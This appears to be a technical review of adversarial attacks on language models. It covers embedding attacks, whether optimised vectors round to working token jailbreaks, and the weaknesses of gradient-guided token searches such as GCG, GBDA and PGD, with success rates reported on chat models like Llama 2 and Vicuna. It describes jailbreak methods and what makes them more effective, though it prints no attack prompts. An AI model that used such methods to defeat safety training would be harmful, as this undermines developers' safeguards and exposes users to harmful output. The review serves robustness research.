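They tested it with one to five vectors on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and counted a success only when the model generated the whole string exactly. For each number of vectors, success stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. That length grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. The ceiling was 8 to 20 times higher than the attacks achieved on book text, or 5 to 11 times higher after allowing for the uneven shape of the space the models actually use.

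### Thinner evidence for tokens

All three later groups optimised vectors. Meyer and colleagues call a direct search over token prompts intractable, so Fort's comparison on one 70M model still provides most of the evidence on the gap between vectors and tokens.

The limited evidence on token prompts fits this loosely. Bhargava and colleagues forced an arbitrary next token in Falcon-7B just under half the time with prompts of at most 10 tokens, which is close to Fort's average of 11.7 tokens for a single target. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes a search for token prompts that make Pythia models output exact strings. For random strings, the search never found a prompt shorter than the string itself, as expected from the counting limit on short prompts.

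*Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) reports a much worse ratio of input bits to output bits. In one example, 256 attack tokens made the model output a particular 15-digit number. The number carries about 50 bits and the attack tokens roughly 4,000, or about 80 input bits per output bit. However, 256 was the length used in that example, not necessarily the shortest that would work. The same experiments suggest that attack length may have to grow more than proportionally with target length, which would contradict the linear relationship Fort found for tokens, but random variation in the search makes this hard to establish.

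### Exact strings and compliant answers

Forcing a random string is harder than getting a chat model to comply with a harmful request. For a harmful request, the attacker usually wants a short opening to which the model already assigns some probability, and the results on information gain suggest that the number of attack tokens needed depends on how improbable that opening is. Suppose a chat model's target loss for a ten-token opening is 20 before the attack, which is about 29 bits (20 / ln 2). At Fort's token rate of 8.3, reducing that loss to zero would take about 240 input bits, or 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. Forcing ten random tokens would take 83 attack tokens.

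This is only an illustration, because Fort's rate comes from a small model that never learned to refuse. A single unusual token could also trigger a compliant opening, for example because the two happened to be linked in the training data.

It is therefore unclear whether safety training raises χ. The peer-reviewed version of *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) presents the activation results as upper bounds on how susceptible models are, which is a safer reading than treating them as a forecast for chat models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied larger models under attack and found that they were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. But it measured success rates on classification tasks, which can't be converted into bits.

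The capacity of a single vector also matters for tests that use free vectors to find out what a model can do. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes counting how many optimised vectors it takes to bring out a behaviour, and treats a behaviour that needs only one as "natural" to the model. But one vector can also make Llama 3.1 8B recite hundreds of random words, which is not a natural behaviour. The proposal avoids most of this problem by optimising the vectors over a set of examples instead of one string. This means a large n in Fort's formula, which leaves the attacker fewer bits for each example. An embedding attack optimised separately for each harmful request has n = 1, so it can use its full capacity on a single opening.

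## How far optimised vectors lie from the vectors of real tokens

An embedding attack can encode thousands of bits in one vector, and the optimisation itself does not keep that vector near the vector of any real token. An attacker who can only type needs a token sequence that reproduces the result, and the result is called realizable if such a sequence exists. The term has one strict sense and two looser ones, and the evidence differs for each.

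### Three senses of "realizable"

A vector can be realizable in three senses, from strictest to loosest. It is exactly realizable if it is a row of the embedding matrix E. It is realizable by rounding if the nearest row of E has the same effect on the model. Its effect is realizable by other text if some token sequence, however different, also produces it. For a jailbreak, this means getting a compliant answer to the same request.

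Suppose the embedding dimension d is 1, the vocabulary has three tokens with embeddings 0, 2.5 and 5, and the model complies when the input is between 0.8 and 1.2 or above 4. An optimiser that starts at 0 and moves upwards until the model complies might stop at 0.85. No token has that embedding, and rounding to the nearest token, at 0, produces a refusal. But the token at 5 produces compliance, so other text can have the same effect even though the vector is neither exactly realizable nor realizable by rounding.

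Rounding replaces each optimised vector with the nearest token's vector. If the two already match, rounding changes nothing. If the attack still works after rounding, the resulting tokens form a working text attack. If it fails, a different text might still work, so the failure is only weak evidence that no text would. Optimisers almost never land exactly on a token's vector, so experiments can tell us more about whether attacks survive rounding and whether other text has the same effect than about exact matches.

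### Rounding and the distances between tokens

Nearest-neighbour rounding picks the row of E closest to each optimised vector. Closeness can mean Euclidean distance, which is the length of the difference between two vectors, or cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, and equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Some researchers use the plain dot product instead.

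Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can give different nearest tokens for the same optimised vector. Suppose token A has the embedding (1, 0), token B has the embedding (3, 3), and the optimised vector is (1, 0.6). Its Euclidean distance is 0.6 from A and about 3.1 from B, so it rounds to A. Its cosine similarity is 0.86 with A and 0.97 with B, so by that measure it rounds to B. The dot product is also higher with B, but this is true even of A's own embedding, whose dot product is 1 with itself and 3 with B.

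The distances between rows of the embedding matrix set the scale for what counts as a small change. Let D be the Euclidean distance from a token's embedding to its nearest neighbour. A vector that has moved less than D/2 from the token must round back to it, since every other row is more than D/2 away. A vector can often move much further and still round back. Moving at right angles to the line between two tokens never brings it closer to the other token, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions most directions are nearly at right angles to any given line.

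Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, estimated the local dimension around tokens in the embedding spaces of GPT-2, Pythia 6.9B, Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They measured how quickly the number of tokens within a given distance of a token grew as that distance increased. The number grows with the square of the distance on a flat sheet, which has two dimensions, and with the cube in a solid, which has three. Around GPT-2's "#" token, the local dimension was about 53, far below the 768 dimensions of the full embedding space.

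At dimension 53, a ball with a 10% larger radius holds about 156 times as many tokens (1.1⁵³), so a token like "#" has almost no neighbours up to some distance and a great many just beyond it. But the local dimension varied so much from token to token that, for all four models, Robinson and colleagues rejected the manifold hypothesis, the common assumption that data lie near a smooth surface with the same dimension everywhere. Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies, but their irregular tokens differed substantially, which suggests that training shapes this geometry. This variation makes it hard to choose one distance that counts as "close to a token" for a whole vocabulary, let alone for several models.

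### Vectors that round to unrelated text

All the vectors that round to the same token form a region around that token's vector, called a Voronoi cell. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) examines how much a prompt's behaviour can vary while each of its vectors stays inside a chosen cell.

One set of experiments used GPT-2 models and five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. For each task, a soft prompt was optimised with a penalty for distance from the embeddings of a target text. The 62 target texts were unrelated to the tasks, with 32 being instructions for other tasks and 30 being random sentences from a large corpus. Starting from the target's embeddings, the optimiser usually found vectors that still did the task and whose nearest tokens almost exactly matched the target text. On film reviews, the average word overlap with the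 target was 98%, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. Across the tasks, overlap was typically at least 94%, or roughly one wrong word, and the relative loss of accuracy was under 2%. On one dataset, overlap was 86% and the loss was 2.3%.

Soft prompts that rounded to a correct description of their task did no better than ones that rounded to an irrelevant sentence, with an average accuracy loss of about 1.5% in both cases. It was harder to make a soft prompt round to a chosen text and still do its task when the prompt was very short. At four tokens, the overlap between the rounded prompt and the chosen text fell below 60%. It was easier with larger models, and the accuracy loss on film reviews shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

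Fort's bit counts make this less surprising. At 16 bits per entry, a GPT-2 vector carries 12,288 bits. If all cells were the same size, forcing the vector to round to a chosen token would use only about 16 of them. Khashabi and colleagues offer the similar explanation that each cell contains infinitely many vectors, and a deep network can respond very differently to small differences in its input.

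They worked with small models on classification and did not attack any safety training. They also rounded vectors to tokens by dot product, which is not a true distance, but they prove that infinitely many vectors round to each token under any true distance too. Their experiments still undermine the common practice of interpreting a soft prompt by the text it rounds to, because that text may be unrelated to what the prompt does. They warn that someone could hide a malicious soft prompt behind a harmless-looking description.

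### Why a distance limit would not make the attack realistic

Khashabi and colleagues needed a penalty to keep their vectors near a chosen text, but some attacks on chat models seem to stay near their starting point without one. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) develops a training method to resist jailbreaks and tests it with an embedding attack, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. The attack starts from the embeddings of the harmful request and adjusts them, without adding anything to the prompt.

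An obvious way to vary an attacker's strength is to limit how far the vectors can move. With this in mind, one paper compared the vectors from successful, unrestricted attacks with the starting vectors. The ratio of their lengths and their cosine similarity were both "very close to 1", so there was almost no movement to restrict.

Easley and Farquhar restricted the attacker in two other ways. First, they fixed most of each vector. With only 112 of the 3,584 entries free, the attack still beat the comparison defences more often than it beat their own defence with all entries free, which was 49% of the time. Second, they ignored very small gradients, which in effect set a minimum step. For Gemma 2 9B, this minimum was more than 10,000 times smaller than 0.025, while 99% of the entry-by-entry differences between tokens are larger than 0.025. They still call this restriction essential, because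 without it the attack almost always succeeded against every method. The attack apparently benefits from adjustments far smaller than the differences between tokens, and rounding would remove those adjustments.

Small changes can have such a large effect partly because there are so many of them. If an attacker shifts each of N entries by δ in the direction that lowers the loss, the vectors move a total distance of δ√N. The loss falls by roughly δ times the sum of the N gradient sizes, which grows in proportion to N. A shift of 0.001 in every entry moves one Gemma vector by about 0.06, while two token vectors that differ by 0.025 in every entry are about 1.5 apart.

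A cosine similarity near 1 makes it likely that the vectors round back to the original request. If an optimised vector has similarity c with its starting row, cosine rounding returns that row unless another row has a similarity of at least 2c² − 1 with the starting row. For c = 0.99, the threshold is 0.96, so only a near-duplicate token could replace the original. But "very close to 1" doesn't give an exact value for c, and some tokens may well have near-duplicates.

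If the optimised vectors round back to the tokens they started from, the resulting text is the plain harmful request, which a safety-trained model normally refuses. Limiting how far the vectors can move would then leave the attack as unrealistic as before, because an attacker can submit a slightly altered picture to an image classifier but can't type text that produces a vector between token embeddings. A wider limit doesn't solve the problem either. Once the allowed region reaches other tokens, it may quickly include thousands of them, and almost every point in it still corresponds to no token.

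*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, April 2026) also adjusted the request's own vectors, in four chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On all four models, rounding the adjusted vectors by cosine similarity gave back exactly the original prompt. Yet with the unrounded vectors, two judge models agreed that between 72% and 79% of the answers on one set of requests were harmful. Rounding therefore removes the attack's entire effect and leaves only the success rate of the plain request.

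However, Li, Fung and colleagues designed their attack to stay close to the starting vectors. Its loss penalises distance from them, and after a failed attempt the next one restarts from the original embeddings, partly to keep the text unchanged. They describe the unchanged text as a property of the method, not an empirical measurement. They have therefore shown that a successful attack can stay inside the original cells, but not that every successful attack does.

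They also call the attack invisible at the level of the prompt, which is true in that it adds no strange text. But the prompt is still an openly harmful request, so a filter that looks for such requests could catch it.

### Rounding attacks on chat models

Many embedding attacks add new vectors after the request instead of adjusting the request itself. These vectors have no meaningful original text that rounding to the nearest token embeddings would restore, so rounding could in principle produce a working token attack. Schwinn and colleagues tried this in *Soft Prompt Threats* and found that the rounded vectors did not give an effective attack. They note that earlier work had found the same.

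Some methods round during the search, so the loss is always computed on real tokens. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) reports that one such method, PEZ, performed poorly at jailbreaking in its tests. Easley and Farquhar had more success with PEZ, getting harmful answers to 57% of requests from Gemma 2 9B with its standard safety training, using 60 added tokens and ten tries per request. The effect is realizable for those requests because the added tokens are real. But the search tested rounded sequences throughout, so the result does not show that a vector optimised without rounding would keep its effect when rounded.

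### Using an attacked model to write jailbreaks

Schwinn and colleagues also used optimised vectors to generate jailbreak text without rounding the vectors to real tokens. They optimised one set of vectors on half of a collection of harmful requests until it made Llama 2 comply with harmful requests in general. With the vectors in place, they asked the model to write jailbreak prompts for the other half, 200 for each request. These prompts had a success rate of 43.6%. Without the vectors the rate was 0%, because the model generally declined to write jailbreaks.

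The vectors themselves succeeded on 91.6% of unseen requests, and the text succeeded on 43.6%. The vectors stopped the model from refusing, and the model then wrote the text using what it already knew about persuasive prompts, so the text is not a translation of the vectors. A different model that had never learned to refuse might have written equally good prompts. The experiment therefore supports only the loosest sense of realizable, that some text achieves the same effect, and only for the requests where a text worked. For the rest, it's unclear whether no such text exists or the model failed to write it.

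The 0% baseline measures only whether an unattacked Llama 2 will help write jailbreaks, not whether people or other programs can write jailbreaks that work on Llama 2.

### Decoding the vectors into words

In *LARGO*, Li, Wang and Mao (2025) try to express the vectors themselves in text. They optimise a block of vectors placed after a harmful request, then have the same model describe that block in words. If the resulting text doesn't work as an attack, they convert it back into embeddings and optimise again, for up to 15 rounds. The final text is fluent and usually about an unrelated, harmless subject.

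As a control, the models described random vectors in the same way. The table shows how often the resulting text worked, judged by the absence of refusal phrases and the presence of keywords from the request. The last column gives the success rate expected from 15 independent tries with random vectors, calculated from their measured rate.

| Model | Text from optimised vectors | Text from random vectors | Random vectors, 15 tries (calculated) |
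|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42% | 2.0% | 26% |
| Llama 2 13B | 51% | 2.5% | 32% |
| Phi-3 4B | 79% | 5.5% | 57% |

The calculation matters because the optimised attack gets several chances at each request (successful cases took 6.4 rounds on average). If each random vector had only one chance, repetition explains part of the gap between 2% and 42%. The calculated column probably overstates the effect of repetition, since a request that resists one random text is likely to resist the next. Optimised vectors still do better than the calculated rates in all three models, so some of what makes them work appears to carry over into the text.

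The share of successful vectors that still work after decoding is harder to estimate, because Li, Wang and Mao do not report how often the vectors succeed before decoding. If they nearly always do, as in the experiments of Schwinn and colleagues on the same Llama 2 7B model, the share would be about 42%, or 28% under the stricter judge that Li, Wang and Mao also used. This is only a rough estimate, because the two groups used different requests and judges.

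The decoded text is evidence that other text can reproduce the vectors' effect, but not that rounding can, because the model generated the text freely instead of taking the nearest token at each position. Text can also be used on any model, whereas a vector optimised for one model has no fixed meaning in another because each model has its own embedding matrix. Text that worked on Llama 2 13B also worked on the 7B version 31% of the time, and text from Phi-3 worked on Qwen 2.5 14B, a model from a different developer, 13% of the time.

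Longer texts worked better, with success on Llama 2 7B rising from 13% at 50 tokens to 65% at 300. This fits the earlier finding that token attacks need many more positions than vector attacks do. The 42% in the table is for texts of 200 tokens. Li, Wang and Mao suspect that texts longer than 300 tokens would raise the success rate further.

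## Why gradients guide the search over tokens poorly

A token attacker can compute the same gradient as an embedding attacker but can only replace one token's vector with another's. The gradient describes the loss close to the current vector, and the replacement usually lies far away. Token attacks therefore use gradients to choose candidate replacements, then run the model to see which ones work.

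### Estimating the effect of a swap

Suppose one position in the prompt holds token i, with embedding e_i, and let ∇L be the gradient of the target loss with respect to the vector at that position. If the vector moves by a small amount δ, the loss changes by about δ · ∇L. Swapping token i for token j moves the vector by e_j − e_i, so the estimated change in loss is:

(e_j − e_i) · ∇L

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi et al., 2017) derives this estimate from one-hot vectors. A swap subtracts 1 from entry i of the one-hot vector and adds 1 to entry j, so the estimated change in loss is entry j of the one-hot gradient minus entry i. The input vector is the one-hot vector times E, so by the chain rule entry j of the one-hot gradient equals e_j · ∇L, and the estimate is (e_j − e_i) · ∇L, the same as the one from the embedding gradient. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a search for tokens that models process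 badly, says that estimates from embedding gradients are more accurate than estimates from one-hot gradients, but this can't be right if both refer to the same swap.

The estimate takes little compute. One forward and one backward pass through the model give ∇L at every position, and a matrix multiplication then scores every token in the vocabulary. With 20 positions and the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2, there are 640,000 possible single swaps, and computing their losses exactly would take a forward pass for each.

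Ebrahimi and colleagues used the estimate to attack a character-level classifier that sorted news articles into four categories. The attack changed at most 10% of the characters and fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even counting only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. Random changes did much worse. However, this task is easier than a jailbreak because any of the three wrong categories counts as a success, whereas a jailbreak has to make the model produce a particular opening. The attack also chooses among a small set of characters instead of tens of thousands of tokens.

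### A swap is a long jump

The estimate keeps only the first term of a Taylor series, which writes the loss at a new point in terms of its derivatives at the old one:

L(e_i + δ) = L(e_i) + δ · ∇L + ½ δᵀHδ + …

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Doubling the length of the move δ doubles the gradient term but quadruples the curvature term, so the gradient-only estimate is good for short moves and can be useless for moves as long as the distance between two token embeddings.

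A one-dimensional example shows what goes wrong. Let L(x) = (2x − 1)², and suppose the current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −4. Three other tokens are available:

| Token at | Estimated loss | True loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.4 | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | −5 | 4 | 9 |

The estimate ranks the token at 1.5 first, but that token is the worst of the three. Its estimated loss of −5 is impossible, since neither a square nor the target loss can be negative. The error is 4x² for a jump of length x, so it is small for the two nearby tokens and large for the distant one. The estimated improvement is 4 times the length of the jump, so the most distant token in the downhill direction always ranks first, even though its estimate is the least reliable.

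With many dimensions, direction matters as well. *TAO-Attack* (2026) notes that the dot product mixes the length of a jump with how well it lines up with the downhill direction. Suppose the downhill direction is (1, 0), one token requires a jump of (1, 0) and another a jump of (2, 5). The dot products are 1 and 2, so the estimate ranks the second token higher, although most of that jump goes sideways into a region about which the gradient gives no information. *TAO-Attack* proposes ranking tokens by direction first. *GlitchMiner* instead considers only tokens near the current one, where the estimate is more accurate. In the one-dimensional example, that would exclude the token at 1.5 and leave the right choice, but a search restricted to nearby tokens may miss a good token far away.

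The estimate also treats each position separately. Suppose two positions hold the numbers x and y, both currently 0, and the loss is (x + y − 1)². Replacing either 0 with a 1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0. Replacing both leaves it at 1, although the two estimates add up to a predicted fall of 4. To account for this, Ebrahimi and colleagues recomputed the gradient after each change and used a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once, to find changes that work well together. Each further change then requires another forward and backward pass for every partial solution.

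### Shortlisting with gradients and deciding with the loss

Zou and colleagues designed their attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), to work even though the gradient estimates are inaccurate. At each step, GCG estimates the effect of every token swap at every position the attacker controls and shortlists the best-ranked tokens for each position. It then randomly samples single swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss.

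In the one-dimensional example, a shortlist of one contains only the token at 1.5, which raises the loss from 1 to 4. A shortlist of two adds the token at 0.2, and running the model on both shows that this token lowers the loss to 0.36. So the gradient only has to place a good token somewhere on the list.

The exact evaluations account for nearly all of the computation. A standard GCG run takes about 257,000 passes through the model for one request. *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the figure as 2.57 million, but its stated run length and later comparison both imply a tenth of that. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) calls the gradient "by no means an accurate estimation" of the resulting loss, and therefore tries to reduce the computation spent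 on evaluation rather than remove the step.

The choice of which token swaps to test can greatly affect an attack's success. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, uses the same gradient estimate as GCG but chooses one position in advance and tests swaps only there, while GCG tests swaps across all positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of evaluations and tried to make models output particular harmful strings word for word. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama, and on 57% with Llama 2, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%. The difference was smaller when any compliant answer counted. On Llama 2, GCG then succeeded on 56% of requests and AutoPrompt on 45%.

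### How well the estimate predicts the real change

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested the estimate on a harmless task, searching for short texts that strongly activate a chosen feature of Gemma 2 2B. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that responds to some pattern in text. For 50 features, they took prompts recorded during GCG runs, generated new swaps from the 1,024 top-ranked tokens, and noted which swaps improved the prompt.

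Improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, so a token's rank on the list barely predicted whether it would help. The improvements at the top ranks were larger, though, and made up a disproportionate share of the total gain. The test also compared only tokens within the top 0.4% of a vocabulary of about 256,000. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, the better-ranked ranges did contain more improvements. The estimate is therefore useful for finding promising parts of the vocabulary but poor at ordering individual tokens within them.

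The gradient shortlist also misses many good swaps. Cardoso and colleagues generated a second set of candidates without gradients, by sampling tokens that the model gave high probability at that position. Many of the swaps that helped ranked in the middle by gradient, and another cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, ranked at the very bottom. GCG would never have tested these swaps because they would not have made the shortlist.

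Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, examined where inside the model the gradient fails to predict the loss. They ran GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, then repeatedly changed some of the attack tokens at random and recorded the loss and the internal vectors each time. At each layer, they projected these vectors onto the gradient and measured the correlation with the loss. The correlation was above 0.8 after the 14th of the model's 32 layers, but very weak at the middle layer when they used only the vectors at the attack tokens' own positions. This suggests that the gradient predicts the loss well once the model has combined the information from the whole prompt, and poorly for a single attack token on its own. GCG has to use the gradient for single tokens at the input, before any layer has processed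 them.

Li, Guo and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate estimate would need no shortlist, because the top-ranked token would always be the best one, so they tried to improve the estimate. In a transformer, the gradient flows back through each layer along two paths, the residual connection and the attention layer or MLP beside it. In Llama 2, the two contributions pointed in opposing directions in most layers. Shrinking the contribution from the attention layers and MLPs raised the share of prompts that produced the exact target from 54% to 72%, while shrinking the contribution from the residual connections lowered that share to 0%.

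They combined this with a second correction and compared the result with ordinary GCG on the same model:

| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Exact target produced | Attack success rate | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, few candidates per step | 54% | 38% | 3 minutes |
| GCG, about 25 times as many candidates | 60% | 44% | 85 minutes |
| Corrected gradients, few candidates per step | 87% | 68% | 3 minutes |

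On this model, correcting the gradient helped much more than testing 25 times as many candidates. The corrected values are no longer the true gradient at the current token, but they are a better guide to distant tokens. This fits the explanation that the ordinary gradient guides the search poorly because the jump from one token to another is too long. Li, Guo and colleagues did not directly measure how well the corrected values predict the effect of each swap, so some of the gain could have another cause. The experiment still shows that working token prompts existed for many requests on which ordinary GCG had failed.

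Studies that compare gradients with no gradients are less conclusive. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's exact gradients with approximate ones from a trained predictor and compares the attack with a random suffix. The random suffix did much worse wherever the attack worked at all. But the baseline drew only one suffix per request, while the attack tested many candidates and kept the best, so the comparison can't separate the value of the gradient from the value of the search. A cleaner test would draw the shortlist at random and keep everything else the same.

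*ADAPT* compares GCG with BEAST, which builds a prompt from tokens to which the model assigns high probability and tests each extension by its exact loss, without computing a gradient. Across 486 features, GCG found the stronger prompt 56% of the time and BEAST 44%. GCG did better on features in the early layers, and BEAST did slightly better on those in the last layers. A gradient from a late layer passes back through more of the network, so this may be another sign that distance from the input makes the gradient's estimate less accurate, though late features may also differ from early ones in other ways. Cardoso and colleagues' hybrid, which mixes gradient swaps with swaps proposed by the model, beat GCG on 70% of the features.

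Because the gradient is such a noisy guide, the result of a search depends heavily on luck. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated GCG from identical starting prompts, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation seen in ordinary text. Li, Guo and colleagues ran GCG ten times on Llama 2 7B, each time searching for one suffix that would work on many requests. The average success rate was 27%, but single runs ranged from 0.4% to 56%. A single run could therefore have made the model look almost immune or very vulnerable.

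### Searching over mixtures of tokens

Another approach is to make the problem continuous, so that an attacker can follow gradients in small steps, and then convert the result to tokens. The usual relaxation gives every token in the vocabulary a nonnegative weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses the weighted average of all the embeddings as the input vector. A one-hot vector is the special case in which one token has all the weight.

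Every token is a mixture, and every mixture is a vector, so the lowest loss over mixtures lies between the lowest loss for free vectors and the lowest loss for tokens. In the one-dimensional example, the best vector is 0.5, where the loss is 0. A mixture can reach it by giving weight 0.23 to the token at 1.5 and 0.77 to the token at 0.2. But the attacker has to submit a real token. The token at 0.2 is both the nearest and the one with the most weight, and its loss is 0.36. The rise from 0 to 0.36 is the discretisation gap.

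Rounding a mixture of tokens to a single token is rarely a small change. If k tokens share the weight equally, putting all the weight on one of them moves the weight vector a distance of √(1 − 1/k). For ten tokens this is 0.95, about two-thirds of the distance between two different one-hot vectors. So the methods differ mainly in how they push the weights towards a single token before rounding.

The Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) of 2021 keeps a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position. To evaluate the loss, it adds random noise to the scores that define the distribution and converts them into weights with the Gumbel-softmax formula. A temperature setting controls how concentrated the weights are. At low temperature, nearly all the weight in each sample falls on one token. The final prompt is drawn from the distribution.

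Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, identify a flaw in this scheme. Each sample may be close to one-hot, but nothing pushes the distribution itself to concentrate on one token. If two tokens at each of 20 positions keep a probability of one half, the distribution still covers about a million different prompts. In tests where the model had to output an exact string, Zou and colleagues report final losses of 2.9 for GBDA on Vicuna and 5.0 on Llama 2, against 0.1 and 0.3 for GCG. GBDA never produced the string. They give no loss for the mixtures, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from discretisation.

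**Projected gradient descent.** Geisler and colleagues adjust the token weights directly. After each step, they return the weights to the allowed set by subtracting the same amount from each and setting negative values to zero. For example, weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05 become 0.65, 0.35 and 0. A second correction concentrates the weights further on a few tokens. In one run on a Falcon model with a vocabulary of about 65,000, these corrections left about 10 tokens with nonzero weight at each position.

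At every step, the method also rounds to the token with the largest weight at each position, computes the loss of the resulting text and keeps the text with the lowest loss so far. Like GCG, it chooses its answer by exact loss, but it tests only one text per step. On Vicuna, it reached a success rate of 87% with a minute of compute per request, against 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA, although the judge only checked for refusal phrases. The mean loss was 0.092 for the basic version and 0.078 with the second correction and a variable prompt length. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.01, so the benefit of these additions is uncertain.

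Geisler and colleagues note that the attack sometimes needs many steps to find a better text, and that effective token prompts seem much harder to find than effective relaxed ones. They do not report the loss of the relaxed prompts alongside that of the token prompts, so they give no size for the gap.

Dense-to-sparse optimisation, by Hu and colleagues, starts from the same weights. They found that optimising the weights freely and rounding at the end makes the loss "increase sharply", but they give no figure. Their method limits how many tokens may carry weight at each position and tightens the limit as the attack progresses. The limit is e raised to the number of target tokens that the model still gets wrong. With ten wrong, about 22,000 tokens may share the weight, which barely restricts a vocabulary of 32,000. With two wrong, the limit is about 7. With none wrong, it is 1, so each position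 holds a single token and the mixture has become ordinary text.

Hu and colleagues also avoid computing the weights with a softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities. Under a softmax, a token's gradient shrinks in proportion to its weight, so a weight that has dropped close to zero can hardly grow again. Softmax weights can still work, and *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) describes a method that uses them to reconstruct an unknown prompt from a model's output. The attack by Hu and colleagues succeeded on 26.5% of requests to a model that its developers had trained to resist token attacks. Earlier token attacks had almost never succeeded on that model, so they failed partly because they searched poorly.

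**Regularised relaxation.** Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, don't use mixtures. They optimise free vectors, as an embedding attack does, but add a penalty for distance from the average of all token embeddings, and at the end replace each vector with the nearest token. To measure the effect, they applied the same rounding to the vectors from the unpenalised attack in *Soft Prompt Threats*. The table shows the success rates on 200 harmful requests, counting only answers that two judge models both rated as harmful:

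| Model (about 7 billion parameters) | Unpenalised vectors, rounded | Penalised vectors, rounded | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 5% | 31.5% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 14% | 48% | 21% |
| Falcon | 13% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Mistral | 24.5% | 60.5% | 45% |
| MPT | 17% | 42% | 42% |

The GCG figures come from runs with half as many steps as Zou and colleagues used, and are much lower than the original figures. The comparison doesn't include results for the plain requests without an attack, so some successes may be requests that the model would have answered anyway.

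The penalty may also explain less of the improvement than the table suggests. In a separate test, Jacob Chacko and colleagues switched it off and left the rest of their method unchanged, including small amounts of noise at the start and limits on the size of the gradient. On Llama 2, the rounded vectors still succeeded on 26.5% of requests, so most of the improvement over 5% came from something else. On Vicuna, the rate was 17.5% without the penalty and 36% with a strong one, so most of the improvement there came from the penalty. The penalty probably helps by stopping vectors from drifting far outside the region where tokens lie, since it doesn't pull them towards any particular token. If two tokens sit at −1 and 1, for example, their average is 0, the point between them that is farthest from both.

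These studies report losses or success rates after rounding, but not the losses on both sides of it. Even a measured gap would combine two different things:

discretisation gap = (best token loss − relaxed loss) + (loss after rounding − best token loss)

The first bracket is the difference between what relaxed inputs and tokens can achieve, which no better search would remove. The second arises because the search did not find a better token prompt that exists. In the one-dimensional example, the token at 0.2 is the best one available, so the whole gap of 0.36 falls in the first bracket. With a real model, nobody knows the best token loss unless the experimenter has set up the problem so that a working token sequence is known in advance.

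## Tests in which a working token sequence is known to exist

When a token attack fails against a chat model, either no working text exists or the search missed it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues separated these explanations in 2023 by testing attacks on problems with a known solution, so any failure had to come from the search.

### Finding the answer first

The test problems use GPT-2, which never learned to refuse. The method puts random tokens in front of a piece of Wikipedia text and records which token GPT-2 produces next. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always produces "Obama", but if the preceding tokens include an opening bracket, it may close the bracket instead. Two tokens allow 2.5 billion combinations, so when there are too many sequences to try, the method samples a million of them. The target is the least common continuation, which about one sequence in a million produced.

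Each attack then received the same text and target, and passed if it found any sequence that worked. Across eight sets of problems, the attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens and had to force targets of different lengths. The attacks were GBDA (the 2021 relaxation method) and ARCA, a 2023 method that ranks tokens by a gradient averaged over several trial tokens and then computes the exact loss of the top-ranked ones.

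| Tokens the attack may use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

These problems had more than one solution. If one sequence in a million works, then roughly 10⁸⁸ of GPT-2's 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token sequences work. A million random guesses per problem would solve 63% of the problems, and about 118,000 would match ARCA's 11.1%. A standard GCG run tests about 257,000 sequences. Whether ARCA did better than guessing depends on how many sequences it tried.

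The method can only produce problems that random sampling solves within about a million tries. If only one sequence in 10³⁰ broke a chat model, an attacker choosing 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 would have about 10¹⁰⁵ working sequences, but brute force would never find one. The tests therefore show that these attacks miss fairly common solutions, but don't measure how well they find rare ones.

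### Toxic text and pictures

Carlini and colleagues also ran ARCA and GBDA, each with 30 tokens, against models that can chat. The attacker had to make the model produce one to three tokens of toxic text after a harmless conversation, and could not change the marker that the chat format places before the model's answer. On Vicuna, which had safety training, ARCA succeeded 6% of the time when its tokens came before the user's question and 8% when they came after it. The corresponding rates for GBDA were 0% and 1%.

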